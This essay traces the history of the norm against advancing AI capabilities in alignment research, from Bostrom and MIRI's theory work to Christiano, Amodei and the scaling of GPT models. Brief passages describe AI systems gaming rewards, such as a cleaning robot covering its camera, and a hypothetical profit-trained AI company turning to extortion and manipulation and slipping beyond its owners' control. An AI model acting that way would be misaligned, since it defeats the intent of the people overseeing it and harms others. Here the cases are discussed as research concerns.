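# The norm against advancing AI capabilities in alignment research: its origins and its fit with deep-learning work

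## What the norm asks, and of whom

The norm against advancing AI capabilities is a rule of conduct among people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In its broadest form, it means they should not help make AI systems more capable. It matters most to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because much of their work now uses the same skills and methods as ordinary AI development. The norm has no agreed wording, and people have held stronger and weaker versions of it.

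A student in the last year of a computer science degree might have this fear and want to work on alignment. Alignment teams look for people who can train large neural networks and find out why a training run has gone wrong, and she has done neither. If a company that builds large language models offered her a job on a team that makes training cheaper, she would do both every day. After two years there, she would be a plausible candidate for an alignment team, but she would also have helped the company build stronger models.

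*Anonymous advice*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, illustrates how little agreement there is about such a choice. The organisation asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and eleven replied. One said people should refuse to work at all if their work contributes to the danger, while another advised students not to worry about it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but the norm also has four versions, and the student could follow some of them while breaking others.

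### Four versions

The simplest version of the norm is that researchers should not do capabilities research, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Nate Soares asked for little more than this in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that did much of the early theoretical work on alignment. He asked people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop, but not forever. He wants humanity to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, once it understands what it is doing. He exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect, even where he would weigh the trade-off differently.

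The student's offer falls on the wrong side of that line. It also fits a narrower category that one respondent to 80,000 Hours singled out, which is work on the bottlenecks to AGI. The respondent's main example was more efficient training of large models, and they put most academic machine learning outside the category.

Other jobs are harder to classify. A job-hunter who commented on Soares's request understood that it ruled out research on OpenAI's next model, but asked about building web pages for OpenAI, infrastructure work at a company some way behind the frontier, engineering at Google unrelated to AI, and a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. One reply suggested building applications of existing AI, and doing no web or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities. That advice judges web and infrastructure jobs by the employer rather than by the work itself.

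A different and stricter rule is not to work for organisations that do capabilities research. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), a career review by 80,000 Hours, argues that most jobs at such a company, including those in sales, recruitment and fundraising, speed up its progress by making it more successful. However, the review does not endorse the full rule. It advises readers to avoid most of these jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leadership, and it recommends some posts in alignment, information security and governance even at companies that make the overall situation more dangerous.

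In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a post of this kind. He was to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the written specification they should follow. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology of such companies, Anthropic included, would destroy humanity's future. He thought the company more likely to do good than harm, but he based his decision on whether his own work there would do good. Someone who holds only the rule against capabilities research has little to object to in this, but someone who holds the rule about employers has a great deal.

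A researcher can also do capabilities work without publishing it. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger set out Soares's view that this is the less demanding option for people unwilling to stop. Secret work still brings AGI nearer, since information leaks, but possibly by much less. Bensinger's version of the rule covers not only methods but also announcements that something can be done, even if they don't explain how, presumably because competitors would then think the search worth funding.

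AI companies have found this rule, against publishing results that help capabilities research, the easiest to accept. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, which produces the models its alignment researchers study, because it did not want to speed up progress. It therefore followed the rule about publication while doing what Soares asked people not to do. The student could look for an employer with the same policy. One of the eleven anonymous respondents to 80,000 Hours, among the strictest of them, recommended getting a clear statement from any AI employer that its research will stay closed.

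The same respondent objected to showing off exciting capabilities and to making AI companies look like good investments, since both bring more people and money into the field. This version of the norm is not to draw attention to what AI can do. Anthropic followed something like it for a time. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it publicly until the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

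This version is especially hard for alignment researchers to follow, because warning people about a dangerous ability also draws attention to it. A commenter on Soares's request gave an example. ARC Evals, a group since renamed METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI described the tests in its public report on the model's risks. That report may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that has GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps on its own. The commenter guessed that such programs arrived a few weeks earlier at most as a result, since others were building similar things anyway, and thought the tests were well worth doing. This is one person's estimate, but anyone whose job is to demonstrate risks faces the same trade-off.

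### Who is bound

Soares's version of the norm, as Bensinger reported it, binds each researcher and organisation separately, not as parties to a pact. A researcher who chooses not to shorten the time before AGI helps even if no one else does the same. Some of the anonymous respondents to 80,000 Hours saw it differently. One wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," as if there were an agreement that others could break.

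They also disagreed about whether rank matters. One thought the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities does harm, and warned only senior people who raise money or publicity for a laboratory. Another applied the argument to large laboratories and funders but hardly at all to individuals. A third concluded nearly the opposite, that each very talented person's choice matters a good deal because the field is small and a few top researchers account for much of its progress. The student may take the job under the first two views, though the company offering it should perhaps slow down, but under the third her talent, if she has it, is a reason to refuse.

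Not all alignment researchers hold the norm. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked about 125 of them to rate their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale: that alignment research with some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done, and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents generally disagreed with both. When asked to predict the views of the community as a whole, they wrongly expected their colleagues to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

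The sample came almost entirely from volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, so it may not represent researchers who never use the forum. The first statement is also stricter than anything in Soares's request, which exempts alignment work with side effects. A respondent could reject the statement and still refuse the student's job, and about two-thirds of the sample supported pausing or slowing AI development. The wrong prediction is more interesting, because researchers who believe that their colleagues disapprove of any side effect on capabilities may avoid such work even though few of those colleagues would mind. In a footnote, Carlsmith made the related complaint that parts of the AI safety community had been "overly purist" about side effects, though he allowed that there are arguments on both sides.

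### The kinds of research

An example of capabilities research is changing the training method to produce an equally good model with half the computing power. Alignment research is more varied, and two of its branches matter for the history of the norm.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, and MIRI is the organisation best known for it. One result concerns two computer programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the programs are identical and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Both end up cooperating, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why,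 let C be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if C has a proof, then C is true, because the program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that a formal system able to prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. So a proof of C exists, and given a long enough search both programs find it and cooperate. The result bears on how agents that understand each other's reasoning might reach agreement, but it is of almost no use to an engineer who wants a better language model.

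Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI built with known methods such as deep learning, without waiting for new insight into the nature of intelligence. Researchers today usually work with language models, and later disputes depend on how developers make them.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). Grammar, arithmetic and facts about chemistry all help to predict text, so the network acquires a wide range of abilities that nobody programmed into it. The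 result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with a list of more questions. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further for a more specific purpose, using sample answers written by people, people's ratings of the model's own answers, or automatic checks, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

The standard example of prosaic alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and fine-tuning moves the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes the model behave more as its users want, which also makes it a better product. Anthropic acknowledged the long debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said that it was.

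One of the anonymous respondents to 80,000 Hours distinguished the two effects by arguing that this sort of fine-tuning makes a model more useful without greatly improving the base model's understanding of the world, and that the risk comes from that understanding. The 80,000 Hours review likewise judged that work after pretraining contributes less to acceleration than larger training runs do, though it noted that good products attract investment, which pays for the larger runs. That ranking is now dated, since developers have since made large gains in ability through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

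### The basic argument

Behind all four versions lies the same short argument:

1. If people build AGI before they know how to align it, the result may be a catastrophe.
2. Learning how to align it takes years.
3. Gains in capabilities bring AGI nearer and so leave fewer years.
4. A capability gain therefore carries a cost, and the cost is the same when an alignment researcher makes the gain.

An anonymous respondent to 80,000 Hours illustrated the second step with invented numbers. Suppose that some part of the alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that the world survives for 5 years after the first AGI. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those 5 years, but the other half would take 10 years of work before AGI arrives. Capability gains that bring AGI forward by a year would leave only 9 years for that work.

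This argument shows only that advancing capabilities does some harm. Prohibiting it also requires the claim that the benefits almost never outweigh that harm. The respondent with the invented numbers made this claim, judging that the harm of hastening AGI completely outweighs gains such as influence over colleagues. Bensinger gave a further reason on Soares's behalf: where capabilities research helps alignment at all, it helps with work that more people could speed up, while the shortage is of work that has to be done in sequence. The 80,000 Hours review called the simple argument very powerful but still treated it as something that other considerations can outweigh. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work where accelerating progress is "a primary effect", which leaves room for a good deal of alignment research.

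People later disputed three of the premises. The first is that researchers can tell capabilities research from alignment research. If they can't, the student cannot know whether she is keeping the rule. Commenters on Soares's request already disagreed about this. One held that the two do not separate cleanly in deep learning, and another that measurement can separate them. The second premise is that one person's contribution matters. If the company would fill the post the next day with someone just as good, she loses the training by refusing, without delaying AGI. The third is that AGI is safer if it arrives later. That could be false if unused computing power accumulated in the meantime, which the literature calls an overhang, and progress then came all at once.

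## Before 2015: how the norm arose among theorists

The oldest idea behind the norm concerns technology in general. Nick Bostrom, who wanted advanced AI sooner, proposed it in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), a survey of the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that bans could hold back any technology with large commercial potential, because too many governments act independently, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot a single breach could be fatal to humanity. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He used the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors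 while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He wrote that it has its own dangers, but that people will have to face them eventually whatever they do, and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks. For instance, it could advise on policy or shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanobots and a working defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it let people copy human minds onto computers and reach superintelligence that way.

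This advice assumes that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can use the extra time to learn how to control it, the same policy would be to delay it. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), applied the idea within AI. They called for differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing risk-reducing knowledge over risk-increasing knowledge, so that AI safety research would outpace AI capability research.

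The principle of differential progress is weaker than the norm, because it permits capabilities research that helps safety more than it helps capability. Justifying something like a prohibition also requires a reason to think that the time lost before advanced AI arrives is worth more than the safety work gained in exchange, and theorists at MIRI thought they had one.

### Friendly AI and the economy

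They first discussed it at length in an argument about economics. In June 2013 Yudkowsky, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), asked whether a poorer world might be a safer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. He had grown up regarding economic growth as one of the main sources of human welfare, and he still thought that right for a world of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI and the unfriendly kind, and his reasoning about the race went roughly like this:

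1. Friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without losing its goals, and probably also a method for giving it the right goals. Such theories grow by one insight building on another, so much of the work has to happen in sequence.
2. Unfriendly AI needs less theory. Developers can cobble it together from many pieces, which lets many teams work at once, and raw computing power helps them more.
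3. Economic growth supplies both sides with people and computers, but the unfriendly side can make better use of them.
4. Faster growth therefore brings the deadline nearer without speeding up the theory to match.

In a response the same month, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Grace (2013) summarized the reasoning: a faster-paced economy puts safety work at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer the default path to unfriendly AI to end in 2055 rather than 2035.

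He was asking whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up the economy. He did not propose that anyone slow it down, which he thought would have very small effects and carry risks of its own. He had some ideas for raising growth but felt inhibited about them, because he did not want to try things that would leave everyone worse off if they worked, however unlikely that was. If one replaces growth with AI capabilities, this is already very close to the norm. It even includes the idea that people later found hardest to accept, that the small size of one person's contribution is no excuse.

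Yudkowsky also anticipated a common defence of capabilities research. He conceded that growth would bring more money and more clever people to Friendly AI, but said it would also bring them to the rest of AI. He thought arguments for growth were spurious if they counted only the benefit to Friendly AI.

In the comments, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, tested this argument with a simple model. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people currently do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. In either case Friendly AI has received only 100 of its 2,000 units by then, because growth speeds up both kinds of work equally. But growth removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed the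 odds. Yudkowsky suggested that the movement of people worried about such risks, which was growing faster than the economy, might be what changed them. Another commenter pointed out that the movement's growth might itself depend on the economy. Dai said the discussion had left him less certain that slower growth was good.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later joined OpenAI, objected to the whole structure. He broke the argument into five claims:

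- the future depends mainly on whether the first advanced AI is friendly;
- it will arrive quite soon, and relevant work is already under way;
- the outcome turns mainly on having a theory of stable goals;
- what makes that theory harder to develop than unfriendly AI is its serial depth;
- a 1 per cent boost to the economy noticeably changes how far AI work runs in parallel.

He saw no way to give any of the five more than a 50 per cent chance, and he put the chance that all of them hold below 1 per cent.

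Yudkowsky replied that this method can make almost anything look improbable, including events that have already happened. A list of everything a moon landing supposedly required would have made the landing look impossible, because such lists include unnecessary steps and leave out other ways to succeed. He also considered the claims more likely than Christiano did, and did not think they were independent. The joint probability of five independent claims rises from about 3 per cent to about 33 per cent if each is 80 per cent likely rather than 50.

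Christiano argued that growth improves education, public discussion and government, while wars and accidents do not become proportionally more frequent. A better-educated world might be more likely to delay a dangerous system when it should. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would bring the decision whether to delay sooner, with less theory to guide it.

The fifth claim hardly matters for the norm itself, because a person who finds a cheaper way to train AI systems affects AI directly, without going through the economy. One commenter had also noted that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other effect could outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between America and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. The third and fourth claims, that safety depends on a theory and that the theory takes a long sequence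 of insights, still matter for the norm.

### Why serial time might be worth more

Soares illustrated the fourth claim with numbers when he restated the argument in 2022. Suppose, he wrote, that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings it two years nearer leaves 24 years, too few to finish the long pieces, even if that work also completes the other 900 person-years.

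Soares believed the slow work is the bottleneck, though he did not believe these exact figures. He thought studying how a system behaves is the easiest work to divide, because many people can make observations at once. If researchers had good tools for looking inside the first artificial mind, many of them could study it together. He thought the hardest work to divide is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often develops around subtly bad concepts, and progress waits for a new generation that has learned the techniques but is young enough to see the problem afresh. A field that needs three such turnovers can't fit them into five years by hiring, and he considered even 25 years fast.

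This history gives the argument much of its force but also limits what it can prove. Soares's examples, such as general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, come from highly theoretical work. They show that deep theory can be slow, but not that alignment is a problem of deep theory. Someone who expects to solve alignment by experiment would look at different parts of the history of science.

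A smaller case makes the trade easier to see. Imagine a project that yields 10 researcher-years of useful alignment work but also brings advanced AI two weeks nearer. Two weeks is 2/52 of a year, so everyone in the field loses that much working time. If N people work on alignment, the net gain in researcher-years is:

10 − N × 2/52

With 20 people in the field, the loss is under one researcher-year and the project looks excellent. The loss equals the benefit at 260 people. With 300, the loss is about 11.5 researcher-years, and the project does slightly more harm than good.

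N should be the size of the field just before advanced AI arrives, because the missing two weeks come off the end. Twenty theorists who expected many colleagues to join them therefore could not use their own small number to justify advancing capabilities. However, early work may be worth more than work done in the last two weeks, because others can build on it for years.

So far, this counts only the amount of work, but some of the work has to be done in sequence. In Soares's model, the long pieces take 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. Twenty-six projects like this one would use up that year and yield 260 researcher-years of work. None of them would look disastrous on its own, but the next project would make the long pieces impossible to finish in time. More money or people could replace lost researcher-years, but not the years lost from work that must be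 done in sequence. This may be the best reason for making the norm a rule instead of judging each project separately.

The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers, though. If the longest piece took 10 years, there would be 16 years to spare, and losing two weeks would make no difference. If it took 40 years, the work would already be too late. The two weeks matter only if the time needed is close to the time available, and nobody knows either. If the gap between them is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 50-year range that includes zero, losing two weeks lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.08 percentage points. That is a real loss when the stakes are this high, but the 10 researcher-years might easily raise the chance by more.

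Soares imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who objects that alignment is hard because nobody has an artificial mind to study. The researcher proposes to help build one and then pause at the brink. Soares answered that little time would be left by then, because others would make the same discoveries, the field would already have published most of the critical insights, computer security is poor, and some people would persuade themselves to carry on. The researcher replies that many more people would be working on alignment by that point. Soares said that even if this were true, they would speed up only the work that can be done in parallel.

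One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a solution to alignment would not by itself protect the world, because other companies and governments could go on training systems without it. If so, alignment progress is worth less than the people producing it suppose, and trading time for it looks even worse. Another commenter replied that developers would have good reason to use alignment methods that required no extra resources and made AI more useful.

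The other difficulty, which is harder to answer, is that most of the ways research could help alignment have not happened yet, so one can tell a story in which almost any project does good on balance, and another in which it does harm. Researchers want their own work to come out well, so they usually conclude that it does. This objection weakens the arithmetic above, which takes the 10 researcher-years and the two weeks as given, because nobody has those figures for a real project. But it doesn't clearly favour either side, since a person who distrusts such estimates might ignore them and do whatever research seems interesting, or might adopt a flat rule against capabilities research because a flat rule is harder to bend.

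Soares's own position is open to the same suspicion, because it makes an exception for the kind of research for which his institute is best known. He wrote that some research in agent foundations might also advance capabilities, but that he felt much more positive about those cases. He gave reasonable grounds for this: the alignment work in them is more serial, and success would teach people more about how to control AI. The researchers would also be more likely to keep a dangerous discovery quiet, and the rest of the field would be slower to pick it up if it leaked. In a footnote he gave a reason against his preference, which is that if unusual research brings AGI nearer at all, it is more likely to bring it much nearer.

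### Work that needed no trained models

MIRI's 2014 research programme shows what alignment work looked like to people who thought this way. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how people can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify good goals formally, and how they can ensure that the agent helps them correct its design, since they will make mistakes. Most of the problems they thought researchers could already tackle came under the first question.

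One problem starts from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His ideal predictor receives one bit at a time from its surroundings. To predict the next bit, it considers every computable process that could have produced the bits so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This predictor sits outside the world it predicts, while a real machine runs on hardware inside that world. Soares and Fallenstein asked which worlds such a machine should consider possible, how it should decide which of them are simpler, and how to score its performance.

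Another problem concerns goals. Suppose programmers tell a machine to produce diamond, which they define as a certain arrangement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum mechanics and models the world in those terms instead. Something in the new model still corresponds to diamond, but the programmers' definition does not identify it, so the machine needs a way to find it.

Work on either of these doesn't require training a neural network. Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess, a program that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but programmers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. The agenda was meant to do the same for intelligence in general. They argued that testing alone would not be enough, and gave the example of an evolutionary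 algorithm tasked with building an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Engineers who had tested the algorithm only in simulation would not have predicted this. And since nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, they thought most other alignment work would be difficult or impossible to begin in advance.

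These researchers, such as a logician in Berkeley in 2014, gave up very little by following the norm. Their work didn't require large computers, experience of training big models or a job at a company that had them. They weren't producing record results on benchmarks, so they had few to withhold. Slower progress in AI also helped them, because they were short of time. The student in the earlier example gives up something valuable when she refuses a capabilities job, because she needs to learn how large models work.

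The theorists may have both chosen theory and valued time because they believed that alignment depends on a long sequence of insights. Anyone who believes this will tend to do mathematics and to want AGI later, so the fact that the norm suited the theorists doesn't show that this is why they believed in it. But if the belief about insights is wrong, both their choice of research and the serial-time argument lose support.

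### Did the norm guide the theorists?

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, doubts that a concern with differential impact did much to guide MIRI's choice of research. He thinks this concern began as a background consideration and became important later, when the effective altruism movement brought in a habit of justifying research by its expected consequences. He cites Soares's 2015 account that MIRI looked for problems people could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, and a 2018 dialogue in which Yudkowsky's stand-in keeps warning against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its uses.

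The 2014 agenda counts against the stronger reading of this. Soares and Fallenstein listed four tests for including a problem:

- researchers can make progress on it now;
- few others are working on it;
- people cannot safely leave it to AI systems;
- its solution would help in designing aligned systems "in particular", as opposed to intelligent systems in general.

They explained the last of these by the danger that people might build powerful AI long before they had the tools to use it safely. Differential progress was therefore a stated criterion for choosing research a year before the account that Ngo quotes. Researchers may well have picked problems that they found deep and used the criterion to justify them afterwards. Still, others in their circle reasoned in the same way. In a 2013 comment on Yudkowsky's post, Dai argued for working on how to give an AI its values before working on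 how it could improve itself stably. One of his three reasons was that work on values is less useful for building unfriendly AI.

The same passages bear on whether people thought theory itself was too dangerous to publish. In 2014 they handled the risk mainly by choosing which topics to work on. MIRI published the agenda, including its open problems, as a technical report, and did not keep its results private by default until 2018. Dai's reason shows, however, that people already saw some theory as riskier than other theory. Soares later asked researchers in agent foundations not to publish large advances that were likely to bring AGI nearer. But one early contributor, credited in the paper on cooperating programs with its main result, has since written that the field has little connection to the AI that companies now build. If that is right, the theory was fairly safe to publish, but it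 would also have done little for alignment.

Dai says that MIRI spent years planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If he is right, the norm would look rather different. He relies on a plan that MIRI stated around 2013 and, as far as he can remember or find, did not clearly retract until much later. He also says that a former employee told him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He adds that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would act on humanity's values as a whole, and towards a more limited one that would carry out a particular task decisive for the world's safety.

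Another commenter found the claim about 2016 hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that he did his crying in 2015, which the commenter took to mean that Yudkowsky had by then given up hope of solving alignment in time. Ngo asked Dai for a source and suspected him of overstating the case. He also argued that such a plan fails gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and a team that got stuck there would never have reached the dangerous part. But in the later *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote that MIRI, as he understood it, had tried to build AGI based on agent foundations, and he referred readers to Dai for the details.

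The evidence for an early plan is stronger than the evidence that it survived to 2016, which rests on a second-hand report and the absence of a retraction. Yudkowsky's 2013 post fits an early plan well enough, since he wrote of wanting more time to work on Friendly AI and of a race that the friendly side might win. A person in that position objects to others building AGI first without the theory, rather than to AGI itself, and can follow a rule against advancing capabilities until the theory is finished. This position agrees with Soares's later request, which also looked forward to AGI once people understood what they were doing, but it leaves open who decides when the theory is good enough.

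## 2016 to 2021: alignment research moves into deep learning

The theorists' plan could work only if they finished the theory before anyone built AGI. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had written papers on agent foundations, published an essay about what to do if AGI might come first. He considered what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can do what people do but that developers could build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would use existing learning algorithms, much more computing power and a lot of tinkering. Christiano thought that aligning such a system should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

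### The case for working on prosaic AI

Christiano thought developers would most likely train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. This works well when a computer can calculate the reward, as it can with the score in a game, but nobody knew how to calculate whether a system was doing what people wanted. He imagined an automated company trained with profit as its reward. It might make widgets more cheaply than its human competitors, and it might also be better at lobbying, extortion and manipulation. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but they could no longer count on that control once such companies were much more powerful than their owners and the police.

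Developers could limit their systems enough to keep control of them. But any developer who didn't would gain an economic advantage, and a few such developers with very powerful systems might overtake a careful majority. Christiano expected that the world would probably cope, but he still thought the chance of a very bad outcome was unreasonably high.

Paul Christiano doubted that building prosaic AGI would show people how to align it. Developers would learn which approach works, fill in many details and collect experimental data, and having the system in front of them might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But a lack of that sort of information was not what held back the existing alignment proposals. In 2016 a programmer could write code that might conceivably produce a superhuman system, given enough computing power. Nobody could write comparable code for an alignment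 proposal, or even say which experiments to run, without some good ideas first.

Some people objected that nobody could do useful alignment work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, people may already know roughly what it looks like. He also set an upper bound on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose an alignment method has to fit the final system's architecture, and the most likely architecture has probability p. A researcher who works on that one now has probability p of being right. Knowing the architecture in advance would raise this to 1, so it would multiply the expected value of the work by at most 1/p. If p is 25 per cent, an hour of work is up to four times as valuable once the architecture is known, but waiting makes sense only if plenty of hours remain afterwards.

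Others, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano answered that nobody had an argument strong enough to justify confidence in this. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, which is as hard as showing that nobody can break into a computer system. He argued that if the problem is infeasible, people need to know, because they could not quickly catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of infeasibility before they seriously considered building AI in some other way.

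Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, and guessed that an hour of alignment work would be perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as otherwise. The two estimates support each other, because an AGI that comes soon leaves little time for new discoveries and is therefore more likely to be prosaic. The 10 per cent figure now looks cautious, since developers have made a great deal of progress with neural networks and more computing power. Even Richard Ngo, who criticizes much of what Christiano did next in *What just happened?*, credits him with being right about this.

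Christiano was also more hopeful than MIRI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI thought. Many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, which inclined him to think that AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. His goal was also less demanding. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. His optimism weakens the argument from serial time for the norm.

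In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research funding, Christiano still put differential progress first among his criteria.

### Safety as a problem in machine learning

Five months before the essay, Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which brought some of the same concerns to machine-learning researchers. The paper discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and lists five practical research problems. Two of them arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. In the first, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes quickly may break whatever stands in its way, because its objective doesn't include avoiding damage. In the second, a system may find a way to collect its reward without doing the job, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and covers its own camera.

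A researcher could study either problem in a small simulation without holding any view about superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, rather than from an institute dedicated to AI risk. Ngo treats the paper as an early step in a shift towards empirical work that began around the time OpenAI was founded. He names the paper's lead author, Dario Amodei, as one of the main people behind the new approach, although Amodei published little about his views.

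MIRI itself took some interest in machine learning. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and noted that many of them already interested the wider field. The agenda required that solutions also work for systems much more capable than those of 2016. Taylor considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or failing to think of some strategy.

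This condition is awkward for anyone who learns by experiment, because the systems available to test are always weaker than the ones people are worried about. A method may succeed on these systems only because they are weak. Researchers can reason about stronger systems, as the theorists did, or they can build stronger systems, which conflicts with the norm.

### Where the norm began to hurt

Christiano's career followed the field's move into deep learning. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI to do alignment research and eventually ran its language-model alignment team. That work required language models, which alignment researchers working in logic had not needed.

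Alignment research on deep learning required capable models. If researchers want to know whether people can supervise a system on tasks they can't easily check, they need a system that can do those tasks. Someone has to train it, usually a company that will also want to sell it or train a better one. Alignment and capabilities work also use the same skills, so a person who has learned to run large training jobs for an alignment team could do so for a capabilities team the following month.

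Success at alignment also makes the models more useful. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, wrote in a reply to *What just happened?* that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. He therefore thought it basically inevitable that progress on alignment would speed up their commercial use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, to which Christiano's team at OpenAI contributed, became the best-known example of this.

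Soares's exemption for unwanted side effects covers much of this. A larger model that a company trains for safety research is a harder case, because the researchers want the gain in capability, which they need to run their experiments.

### Scaling up for the sake of safety

OpenAI's GPT models are the most important example. The first was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. According to Ngo, Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and later GPT-3, arguing in significant part that this would help alignment research. Ngo quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Amodei also told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come. OpenAI therefore looked for things that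 were not AGI but presented some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling them would prepare it for AGI.

Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher at OpenAI, supported the plan. He told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, and had then decided to make the models stronger. That is reasonable if the models are failing because they can't understand the instructions, since testing a method for conveying human wishes on such a model reveals little about the method. But alignment research will always meet obstacles, and the same reasoning turns each one into a reason for capabilities research.

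Amodei had motives besides safety for scaling up. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 processors, and Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Around 2018 Amodei had written a long document, never released, arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the view that deep learning would keep improving as developers added computing power. That belief was itself a reason to scale up, and it is hard to know how much the safety argument contributed.

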